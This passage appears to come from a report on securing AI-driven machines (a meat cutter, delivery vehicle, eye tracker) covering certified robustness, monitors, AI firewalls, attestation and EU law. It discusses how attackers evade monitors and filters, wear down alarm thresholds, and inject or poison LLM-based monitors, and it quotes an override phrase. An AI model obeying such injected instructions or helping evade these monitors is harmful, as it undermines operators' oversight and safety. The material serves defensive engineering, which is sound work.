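Some methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a model's answer. The best known is randomised smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. A small change by an attacker shifts all the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. The answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than the radius

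R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the picture, pA is the probability of the model's most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability of its second most frequent answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90 per cent of cases.

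The formula follows from the worst case. A change of length r can lower the leader's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) at most and raise the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). R is the length at which the two are equal. For σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.125 × (1.2816 + 1.2816) ≈ 0.32

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture. A change of length 0.32, spread evenly over the 921,600 numbers from the vehicle's camera, alters each by 0.00033, less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. If the change is confined to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and spread evenly there, it alters each number by fewer than five levels. A real sticker changes the colours far more than that, so the guarantee does not cover it. More noise would enlarge the radius, but it would also make the pedestrian harder to recognise.

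The guarantee doesn't cover rotation, fog or a different camera angle either, unless the change is tiny when measured pixel by pixel. It also doesn't mean that the answer is right. If the model overlooks a pedestrian in nearly every noisy copy, the formula certifies that mistake. Formal proofs about software have the same limitation.

The guarantee also applies only to the combined vote, and the software can only estimate pA and pB from many copies, with a margin for error. With 1,000 copies at 20 milliseconds each, one picture would take 20 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle. If the manufacturer goes back to a single run of the model, it loses the guarantee. Certification could still be useful on the testing platform for comparing models, because a better attack can't invalidate its results.

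### The gap between simulation and reality

Even a perfect set of attacks would test only a copy of the machine. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how much that matters with a small model car that had to avoid obstacles on an indoor track. They ran matching tests in pure simulation, with the real car driving by simulated sensor data, with virtual objects inserted into real sensor data, and entirely in the real world. The table gives the number of failed runs.

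| Driving system and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensor data | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-based, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation did not reproduce the lidar-based system's failures, and it showed failures of the camera-based system that did not occur in reality. To find the cause, the researchers gave the lidar-based system the true positions of the obstacles, and it then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The errors came from the simulated sensors, which produced data with too little noise.

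These numbers are small and come from a toy car, and the failures happened without an attacker. The gap between simulation and reality may well be wider for evasion attacks, because they depend on fine details of the picture that a simulator is unlikely to reproduce. Mixed sensor data matched reality best, which suggests that SHASAI's partners could improve their tests at little cost by inserting virtual posters and pedestrians into recordings from the real machines. But recordings don't change when the vehicle brakes, so they can replace the simulated camera but not the whole simulation.

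Simulation should be more reliable for attacks on the network. A half-second delay in the video or a forged brake command has much the same effect in a simulator as on the road, provided the simulated brakes are realistic. But a purely virtual platform can't measure a chip's emissions or show whether a voltage dip will make the chip skip a signature check. To test those "infrastructure-specific threats", the partners will need the actual chip on a laboratory bench.

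*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, found that simulation results don't always carry over to vehicles in service, partly because developers compress a model to fit the vehicle's computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits. The companies then repeat the simulation with the compressed model. Attack tests should also be repeated, since compression may change which attacks succeed.

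### What a tester should report

A robust accuracy of 70 per cent can't be interpreted without knowing the limit on the size of the attacker's changes to the input, how that size was measured, and what access the attacker had to the model. Other testers also need to know which attacks were used and with what settings, the number of steps or queries, the computing time, and whether anybody adapted the attacks to the defence. It helps if whoever adapted them didn't design the defence. Every robust accuracy figure should be reported with the clean accuracy and the accuracy of the same model without the defence.

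The number of tests also matters. If a vehicle completes eight simulated runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A vehicle that fails in 31 per cent of runs would get through eight in a row about one time in 20. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit drops to 1 per cent. These limits apply only to the kinds of scene and attack that the testers ran.

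Readers of a simulated test's results need to know which parts of the test were real. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and proposes recording this separately for the scene, the other road users, the sensors, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its steering and brakes, and its computer. A tester can also run each scene with and without the attack, changing nothing else. *Fail2Drive* (2026) uses paired runs to measure how driving software copes with unfamiliar situations, but does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. If the delivery vehicle hits the virtual pedestrian in both runs, the projected pattern wasn't the cause, and the manufacturer has a basic safety problem to fix before it addresses attacks.

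## Monitoring, AI firewalls and attestation in operation

A machine that has passed every test on the platform will still meet situations and attackers that nobody simulated. SHASAI's partners promise services that monitor the system during operation, detect anomalies and "mitigate attacks using AI firewalls and attestation methods", according to CORDIS. Radboud University's page also lists "automated threat response". Neither page specifies a method or a target.

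Monitoring raises an alarm when something unusual happens, an AI firewall blocks what looks like an attack, and attestation shows a remote party which software and weights are running. On the delivery vehicle, monitoring might detect a burst of forged brake commands, a firewall might remove a printed pattern from the camera image, and attestation would reveal that somebody had replaced the weights file.

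### How a monitor learns what is normal

The simplest network monitors compare traffic with a list of known attacks, so they miss anything new. An anomaly detector learns from a period of normal operation. It might learn that a vehicle's brake controller receives 50 evenly spaced messages a second, so a forged command between two genuine ones would stand out. Such detectors can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms, as *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) points out.

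The same idea works for pictures. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three monitors for a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One is a set of fixed rules for the aircraft's position and angle. Another measures four properties of each picture, including its brightness and number of edges, and rejects pictures with values that were very rare in the training data. The third reads the model's activations. The researchers recorded the activations for correct detections, sorted them into groups and stored the range of values in each group. The monitor treats a new detection as suspect if its activations fall outside all these ranges.

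The monitors were tested on 2,212 simulated pictures, and the model made an error on 20.2 per cent of them. Both columns give shares of all 2,212 pictures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Picture properties | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39 per cent of the pictures the model had got right. Dario and colleagues consider this false-alarm rate too high for a safety-critical system.

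When the researchers added heavy random noise, the model failed on 81.6 per cent of the pictures. The monitor of picture properties rejected every picture, while the activation monitor caught the failure on only 4.7 per cent of all pictures. An evasion attack is harder for the monitor of picture properties to detect, because a small, well-chosen change hardly affects brightness or edges. Detection would then depend on the activation monitor, which the researchers didn't test against an attacker.

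### The threshold and the number of false alarms

Most monitors give each input a score s and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold η. Developers set η from recordings of normal operation, so that only a small share α of normal inputs exceeds it:

Pr[s > η | normal operation] = α

Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks, sometimes sharply. *Vmem-φ* (2026) tests a monitor for spiking neural networks, which compute with short pulses. Moving the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile of normal scores cut false alarms from 2.8 to 0.5 per cent, but detection of dropout, one type of sensor fault, fell from 100 to 0.8 per cent.

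Even a very low false-alarm rate adds up over a working day. A camera that takes 30 frames a second for an eight-hour shift produces

30 × 3,600 × 8 = 864,000 frames

and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent then means

864,000 × 0.001 = 864 false alarms

or one every 33 seconds. Suppose one shift in 100 includes an attack that lasts ten seconds. Even if the monitor flags all 300 frames of the attack, the 100 shifts also bring about 86,400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 290 is genuine. Network monitors have the same problem. *BARS* (2026) calculates that a rate of 1 per cent on ten million harmless connections a day gives about 100,000 false alerts, far more than a security team can check.

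### Combining evidence over time

The obvious remedy is to wait for more than one suspicious frame. If false alarms strike frames independently, the chance that three given frames in a row are all false alarms is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The expected number per shift falls from 864 to

864,000 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0009

which is about one in 1,200 shifts. The third frame arrives 67 milliseconds after the first, and at 20 km/h the vehicle travels 0.4 m in that time.

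This rule also makes attacks easier to miss. If the monitor flags 80 per cent of the frames in an attack, it flags three given frames in a row only 51 per cent of the time. Requiring three suspicious frames out of five raises this to 94 per cent and still gives fewer than 0.01 false alarms per shift. The drawback is a delay of up to 133 milliseconds, or 0.7 m of travel.

In practice, false alarms come in bursts, because low sun or a dirty lens affects many consecutive frames. Suppose each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 864 false alarms then form about 86 bursts, of which 81 per cent last at least three frames. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore leaves about 70 false alarms per shift, a much smaller improvement than if false alarms were independent.

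Tests on real driving data also show a modest gain from using several frames. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a lidar-based detector for missed road users, using five summary statistics for each group of activations. They set the threshold to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss. A monitor that used single frames then raised a false alarm on 81.8 per cent of the frames without a miss, compared with 75.9 per cent for one that used four frames spread over 1.5 seconds. Both rates are too high for a remote driver to work with. At a threshold that caught only half of the misses, the false-alarm rate was 23.9 per cent.

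Averaging over a longer period may help, but the delay is too long for a moving vehicle. *Vmem-φ* averages 64 frames for each decision, which takes about 3.2 seconds, and the delivery vehicle would cover 18 m in that time. The delay would be acceptable for the cutting machine if the monitor were meant to detect a slow change, such as chops gradually getting thicker.

Developers can also set the threshold to limit false alarms per shift instead of per frame. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this for robots by taking the largest deviation in each of a few dozen normal runs and setting the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would have triggered an alarm. A factory manager can understand "one false alarm in 20 shifts" more easily than a rate per frame. The rate is only approximate with so few recordings, and it holds only while future shifts resemble the recorded ones.

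That condition often fails. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five intrusion detectors on data from a large technology company's customers. These detectors learn which programs normally start other programs, open files or make connections. When users' activity changed often, three of the five had false-positive rates above 23 per cent with no attack under way. On two real attacks, the detectors' average AUCs were 0.61 and 0.57, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Training a detector on one computer and using it on another lowered the AUC by 27 per cent on average.

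SHASAI's machines should be easier to monitor than office computers, because a machine such as a meat cutter runs the same few programs every day. But the partners will probably have to record normal behaviour separately for each type of machine, and again after major updates. They also need to be sure that the recordings contain no attacks. Xiao and colleagues found that some attackers had broken in before the company installed a detector, which could then learn the attack as normal behaviour.

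### AI firewalls for cameras and for text

An AI firewall filters by content, whereas an ordinary firewall filters mostly by a connection's address and type. For a camera, an AI firewall might cover any area of the picture that resembles an adversarial pattern and pass the rest to the model. For a language model, it checks the prompt for prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions intended to take control of the model.

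SHASAI's demonstrators mainly need the first kind, since all three probably use cameras. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared several such filters. NAPGuard was the best at locating the attacker's pattern, but NutNet protected the detector best despite being only average at locating the pattern. A buyer should therefore ask whether the detector still finds the person after filtering, and how often the filter hides a person when there is no attack, for example by covering a patterned jacket.

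Many camera filters are also too slow. PAD, one of those in the comparison, takes about 30 seconds per image. *PatchBlock* (2026) presents a filter for small devices and reports that, when detecting people, it runs in 0.326 seconds on a laptop and 1.384 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, which it calls feasible for real-time use. If those are times per image, a camera recording 30 frames a second would deliver about 40 more images before the Jetson finished one. The delivery vehicle would travel nearly 8 m in that time, though the cutter could wait that long before each loin.

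Text filters are faster, but their results vary widely. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports tests of such filters on 150 prompt injections and 150 harmless prompts. One small model caught 11 per cent of the attacks, and another caught 61 per cent with 1.3 per cent false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, three of the five larger decision models caught 96 to 99 per cent and the other two about 80 per cent. One filter's detection rate fell to 55 per cent because its answer was sometimes cut off before the verdict, and the surrounding code treated a missing verdict as "harmless". This fault is easy to repair once noticed.

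Suspicious words in harmless prompts cause false positives far more often in some filters than in others. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite filter's false-positive rate rose from 1.77 per cent on prompts with one such word to 10.62 per cent on prompts with three. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) found that filters produced far fewer false positives when they checked the model's answer as well as the prompt.

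Developers have published their own measurements of the delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds and detection of 88 per cent of English prompt injections. For *Gate AI* (2026), the median is 53 milliseconds, but one request in 20 takes 571 milliseconds or longer. Such delays would be tolerable in a communication aid that uses a language model to suggest words. A false positive would be more serious, because the user may well want to say "ignore what I told you before" and the filter could stop them. The designers could apply the filter only to text from outside, such as a web page or an incoming message.

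Attackers who know how a filter works can adapt to it and get past many filters of either kind.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general scheme, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. When the delivery vehicle is about to leave its depot, the exchange could go like this:

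1. The manufacturer's server sends the vehicle a challenge, a fresh random number called a nonce.
2. A protected part of the vehicle's computer gathers the fingerprints of the boot loader, the operating system, the detection software and the weights. Each layer has measured the next before starting it, beginning with the root of trust.
3. The protected part signs the fingerprints and the nonce with a secret key and sends the result back. This is the evidence.
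4. The server checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the fingerprints with the approved ones, called reference values.
5. The server signs its verdict, and the operator's control centre decides whether the vehicle may leave.

Birkholz and colleagues call the vehicle the attester, the server the verifier and the control centre the relying party. The relying party makes the decision, so it can apply its own rules. For instance, it might let a vehicle with slightly outdated software drive home but not start a new delivery.

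Without the nonce, an intruder could record good evidence and later replay it from an altered vehicle. But the nonce proves only that the signature is new. The fingerprints may date from start-up, and they won't show later changes to the weights in memory unless the vehicle measures the weights again.

The vehicle could also use the scheme to check the remote driver's computer before accepting its commands. The manufacturer could encrypt the model's weights and release the key only to a vehicle that has shown it runs approved software, which would make the model harder to steal.

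A positive attestation verdict shows that a device with a trusted key measured specific files. It doesn't show that the model is accurate or free of backdoors, or detect attacks on its inputs, such as a projector in the street. The evidence can't be trusted if an attacker has extracted the signing key, as researchers have done with server processors.

### Attesting training and single results

Attestation can cover a model's training as well as the files on a machine. With *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) trained a model inside Intel's trusted execution environment, and the processor then signed the fingerprints of the training data, the settings and the finished model together. *ExclaveFL* (2024) criticises the more limited approach of measuring only the program at the start, because an auditor would have to repeat the training to link that measurement to the final model.

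A manufacturer could use such a certificate to check that a contractor trained its model on the agreed data with the agreed program. This would make it harder for the contractor to plant a backdoor by manipulating the training, but the certificate would still be valid if the agreed data were poisoned. Duddu and colleagues note that attestation covers which computation took place, but not whether it was correct.

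In *Laminator*, attesting the training added at most 0.32 per cent to its duration. That figure excludes the overhead of the protected environment, because the training without attestation also ran inside it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that this overhead can be substantial for training with a lot of data. The largest model in *Laminator* had fewer than 15 million weights.

Signing each individual result adds proportionally much more time. The increase ranged from 40 to 3,955 per cent, though the highest figure comes from a tiny model that took 0.75 milliseconds without attestation and about 30 with it. For the smaller of two image models, signing added 91 milliseconds, nearly three times the 33 milliseconds between camera frames.

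Most of this is avoidable. The processor can attest a signing key once and then sign each result with that key in software, which cut the extra time for the image model to 68 milliseconds, 63 of which went on computing fingerprints, mainly of the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) computes the weights' fingerprint only once, at start-up, so it would miss later changes to the weights. Signing in software and fingerprinting the weights only once would together reduce the extra time to roughly 5 milliseconds per picture, which a vehicle could probably manage. The vehicle could also sign one batch of 30 pictures every second.

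A signed record of each result would be most useful after an accident, when investigators want to know what the model output and from which picture, but it would not prevent the accident.

### Responding without waiting for a person

Some attacks leave no time to consult a person, so the machine has to respond to the alarm on its own. Only the cutter can simply stop, because stopping can endanger the vehicle and would leave the eye tracker's user unable to communicate. Even the cutter would be idle nearly half the time if it stopped for 30 seconds after every false alarm in the earlier example. This table lists responses that would suit the three machines.

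| Machine | Several suspicious pictures | Failed attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting machine | Stop the blade until a worker has checked the camera | Don't start the shift |
| Delivery vehicle | Slow to walking pace and alert the remote driver | Don't leave the depot; on the road, stop gradually in a safe place |
| Eye tracker | Keep speaking, but ask for a second confirmation of important sentences | Keep speaking, disconnect from the internet and alert a carer |

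Eye tracker users also need a way to call for help that doesn't depend on the tracker, such as a switch pressed with a finger or a cheek.

A failed attestation is stronger evidence than a suspicious picture because a fingerprint either matches or doesn't. But attestation also fails when the vehicle can't reach the server. Treating a missing answer as a failure lets anyone with a jammer stop a delivery, while ignoring it lets an intruder cut the connection and keep running altered software. One compromise is to keep a successful result valid for a few hours, long enough to finish a trip through an area with poor reception.

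Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which a protected timer restarts a device unless the timer regularly receives a fresh positive verdict. This defeats malware that tries to prevent a repair. On the vehicle, the timer should trigger a restart only while the vehicle is parked, since a restart in traffic would be dangerous.

Automatic responses can also affect a whole fleet at once. According to Eurescom, the EU project FORTRESS plans to block a component from transmitting data when a flaw in it becomes public. That makes sense for a server that has a replacement. But if the component were the delivery vehicle's radio software, a single published flaw could cut every remote driver off from their vehicle, including vehicles an attacker couldn't have reached.

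An attacker can also exploit false alarms. They could hold a printed pattern in front of the vehicle every day for two weeks, until the annoyed operator raises the threshold or switches off the response, and then carry out the real attack. Operators should therefore investigate a sudden rise in alarms before changing any settings.

### Whether the monitor is one more thing to attack

An AI-based monitor adds code that reads data an attacker can control, so a flaw in that code could give an intruder a way in. If the monitor uses a language model, an attacker can also hide instructions in the network traffic or poison the documents that the model consults. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* aims to address these attacks. The evidence so far is less worrying for text filters. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large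 Language Models*, 203 prompt injections did not disrupt the filters' own operation, although the filters were only modestly good at detecting them. The injections were ready-made, so an attack written for a particular filter could do better.

How much the objection matters depends on what the monitor is allowed to do. If it can only read data and send alarms, an attacker who fools it is no more dangerous than before it was installed, as long as nobody has removed another safeguard because of it. If it can brake the vehicle or change the vehicle's software, an attacker who controls it can do the same. SHASAI's partners could limit this risk with isolation and least privilege, so that an alarm can make the vehicle slow down but never accelerate, steer or brake hard.

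## What EU law requires of secure AI systems

Manufacturers in the EU used to decide largely for themselves whether to sign updates, list their software components or test a model against attack. EU law is making much of this compulsory. SHASAI "aligns with the CRA, EU AI Act, NIS2 and CSA", according to CORDIS. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers connected products, the AI Act covers AI systems, the NIS2 Directive covers organisations in important sectors, and the Cybersecurity Act (CSA) provides for voluntary certificates.

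| Law | Who has duties | What they must secure | How they show it | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Mainly providers, who develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name | The AI system | Assessment by the provider or an outside body | EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices, EUR 15 million or 3% for breaking the high-risk rules |
| CRA | Mainly manufacturers of connected products | The product, its components and its updates | Usually the manufacturer's own assessment | EUR 15 million or 2.5% |
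| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Their networks and computers, including risks from suppliers | Supervision by national authorities | At least EUR 10 million or 2% for "essential" organisations, EUR 7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones |
| CSA | Companies that choose to be certified | Whatever the certification scheme covers | A certificate or, for low risks, a declaration | Set by each member state |

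The maximum fine is normally the higher figure of each pair. For smaller companies, the AI Act uses the lower one, so a firm with a turnover of EUR 10 million can be fined at most EUR 300,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. Under the CRA, the same firm can still be fined up to EUR 15 million, although the authorities have to take its size into account.

NIS2 mainly concerns the users of machines like SHASAI's. A large meat producer, courier company or hospital has to manage the risks to its networks and report serious incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. NIS2 will still affect manufacturers too small to be covered by it, because such customers will want proof that a new machine is secure. According to the CRA's preamble, that law should make it easier for these customers to meet their supply-chain duties.

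### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act's security requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or education. The second is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if the product laws listed in Annex I require an outside assessment of that product. SHASAI's machines could belong only to the second group.

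In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU's definition of a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new definition as narrower and focused on safety. AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that detects hands near the cutter's blade is clearly a safety component. The model that outlines the meat seems mainly to improve performance, but it probably counts too if a wrong outline can put metal splinters into food.

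Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the lifecycle. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, robustness concerns errors and faults, and the suggested remedies include backup systems. Cybersecurity concerns outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. The provider must take measures, where appropriate, against several attacks specific to AI:

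- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pretrained components and so covers a backdoor in a downloaded model
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, which presumably include the extraction of weights or training data
- the exploitation of flaws in the model.

The measures should "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. These functions are close to SHASAI's own list of tools. However, the article sets no level that a system must reach. A provider can't tell from it whether a robust accuracy of 60 per cent is enough for a pedestrian detector, or how large a change to the image the test should allow. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks that would help.

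Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't explicitly require them to state its accuracy under attack. A buyer could therefore read a high accuracy figure without learning that the model fails under attack. A provider could also take every reasonable precaution against backdoors, as the article requires, and still ship a model that contains one.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

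The CRA applies to hardware and software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. The manufacturer must first assess the risks, then meet whichever of the 13 product requirements are relevant. For example, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and it must protect data, commands and programs against manipulation. Its essential functions should remain available after an incident.

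Eight further requirements cover how manufacturers handle vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must keep a bill of materials that lists at least the direct dependencies, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge. This support must last as long as customers can be expected to use the product, and at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A cutter built to run for 15 years could need 15 years of support, though its maker may take into account how long suppliers support the main components.

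Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours and a detailed notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the detailed notification for an incident. These duties also cover products sold before the CRA applies in full.

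It is unclear how the rules apply to a model's weakness to adversarial examples. The CRA bars products with known exploitable vulnerabilities from sale, but it counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Without that limit, hardly any image model could be sold. Most of the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars had no effect, so they would probably not qualify. A printed pattern that reliably misled a cutter's camera in a working factory probably would. If somebody used it in an attack, the manufacturer would have a day to send the first warning, but finding a remedy could take far longer because most published defences fail against an attacker who knows them.

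Some of SHASAI's tools may face stricter rules than the machines they protect. Most manufacturers can assess their products themselves, but firewalls and intrusion detection systems need an outside assessment or a suitable European certificate. Partners who sell an AI firewall will have to find out whether the stricter rules apply to it. A cutting machine doesn't need an outside assessment just because it contains such a firewall.

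### When the CRA satisfies part of Article 15

Article 12 of the CRA should save the maker of a high-risk AI system from proving its cybersecurity twice. The system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 on three conditions:

1. The product meets the CRA's product requirements.
2. The manufacturer's procedures meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
3. The declaration of conformity under the CRA shows that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15.

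The third condition means that a manufacturer must still deal with the attacks that Article 15 names, so the rule reduces paperwork more than security work. Without that condition, a manufacturer might satisfy the AI Act with good encryption and prompt updates while ignoring a poisoned dataset. The rule also doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so a pedestrian detector that resists attackers but fails in fog could meet the cybersecurity requirements and still violate Article 15.

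The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing how the two laws interact.

### The timetable in December 2026

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for the products in Annex I. It did not change the CRA's dates. NIS2 and the Cybersecurity Act already apply. The last column measures time from SHASAI's start in November 2025.

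| Date | What begins | Previous date | Month of SHASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the CRA | Unchanged | 11 |
| January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Unchanged by the Omnibus | 15 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 26 |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA in full | Unchanged | 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 34 |

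The Commission originally proposed flexible dates. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the dates now in the table. The final law keeps only the fixed dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

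SHASAI ends in April 2029, about 16 months after the CRA applies in full and nine months after the last AI Act date in the table. Manufacturers can't wait for the finished tools, so the partners will have to release usable versions by 2027 to help with the first round of compliance. The delay to the AI Act helps them, because its rules for products would otherwise have applied in month 22, just past the middle of the project.

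Existing designs have even longer to comply. If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk medical eye tracker in July 2028, it can keep selling the same product without meeting Article 15 until it changes the design significantly. This could discourage improvements, because a manufacturer that wants to replace a weak gaze model with a more robust one would have to consider whether the change ends the exemption.

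### Which laws apply to the three machines

No published description of SHASAI's machines is detailed enough to classify them with certainty. The table shows the most likely cases.

| Machine | Main product law | Article 15 of the AI Act | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting machine | Machinery Regulation | Not directly; similar rules due by August 2028 | Applies if the machine can connect to a device or network |
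| Eye tracker sold as a medical device | Medical Devices Regulation | Applies from August 2028 if the device needs an outside assessment | Excluded |
| Eye tracker sold as an ordinary computer accessory | Rules on radio equipment and general product safety | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
| Delivery vehicle approved as a van | Type approval, plus national rules on remote driving | Not directly | Excluded |
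| Delivery vehicle approved as a light vehicle | Type approval for light vehicles, plus national rules | Not directly | Not excluded by name |

The Machinery Regulation already contains some security rules, such as the requirement that a machine's control system withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The Omnibus moved this regulation to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this move takes machines out of the AI Act's technical obligations. The Commission must now add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The cutter's maker therefore knows roughly what the rules will cover but hasn't seen their wording.

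Whether the cutter's AI would be high-risk is also uncertain, because that depends on whether it needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for safety functions based on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether that description covers a model whose weights no longer change after training.

Which rules apply to the eye tracker depends on the purpose its maker declares. The legal definition of a medical device includes products that compensate for a disability, which fits a speech aid well. Medical devices are outside the CRA, and in the lowest risk class the maker can usually assess the device without an outside body, so it isn't high-risk under the AI Act either. A device that somebody depends on to call for help could therefore fall outside both the CRA and the AI Act's high-risk rules. It would still have to meet the medical device rules,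 which cover information security but don't list attacks on AI as Article 15 does. A diagnostic function, such as the one Irisbond advertises, would probably put the device in a higher class and make Article 15 apply.

The CRA excludes vehicles covered by Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's general safety rules for cars, vans and lorries. Their type approval includes a cybersecurity assessment under UN Regulation 155. The CRA does not exclude light vehicles such as quadricycles. It adds protection against cyberattacks to what their type approval must cover, and the Commission may limit the CRA's application where other rules protect equally well. A small pavement robot without a seat may not need type approval at all, and would then probably count as machinery, like the cutter. National rules, such as Germany's five-year trial, determine whether someone may drive any of these vehicles remotely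 on public roads.

The CRA may therefore not apply to two of the three machines as complete products. It still covers many of the chips, cameras and programs inside them, because components sold separately count as products too. In the most likely cases, the shortcut from the CRA to Article 15 would help none of the three machines. The CRA covers the cutter, but Article 15 does not directly apply to it. The medical eye tracker can come under Article 15 but not the CRA, and a delivery van comes directly under neither.

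The partners can test prototypes before these products go on sale. The Omnibus lets providers test high-risk AI in medical devices under real conditions, subject to safeguards. For machinery and vehicles, each member state decides whether to allow such tests under the AI Act.

### Standards and certificates

A provider that wants to know what "appropriate" means in Article 15 will look for a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission requested and then referenced in the EU's Official Journal. Following one is voluntary, but it creates a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. Without a standard, each provider has to defend its own interpretation.

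The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18282, a standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (July 2026) describes the AI Act's standards as still to be published. ETSI's EN 304 223 on AI security already exists, but its status as a European standard doesn't by itself create the presumption of conformity. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request joint standards for the AI Act and the product laws. These will build on the harmonised standards for each law, so they will probably arrive later.

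A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act also creates the same presumption under the CRA for the requirements it covers. The Commission can make certificates compulsory for critical products such as secure elements, which are tamper-resistant chips that can serve as a root of trust. The first certification scheme did not come until January 2024, nearly five years after the Act. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revision under which new schemes would normally take a year to develop and organisations could have their own security certified as well as their products.

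Six months later it presented an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. According to Design & Reuse's *EU unveils action plan for AI and cybersecurity*, a new EU facility will evaluate the cyber risks of advanced AI models from 2027. ENISA will help draw up guidance on how organisations can access such models for defence. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will also build a secure platform on which operators in critical sectors can test AI systems in simulated environments.

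The evaluation facility is meant for models far larger than a pedestrian detector. Access to advanced models could help small manufacturers find flaws in their software before attackers with similar models do. The secure platform resembles SHASAI's testing platform, and its intended users include operators in transport and health care. SHASAI's partners could offer their attack suites to the secure platform, which might keep the suites in use after the project ends.

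### Overlapping rules and the case against delay

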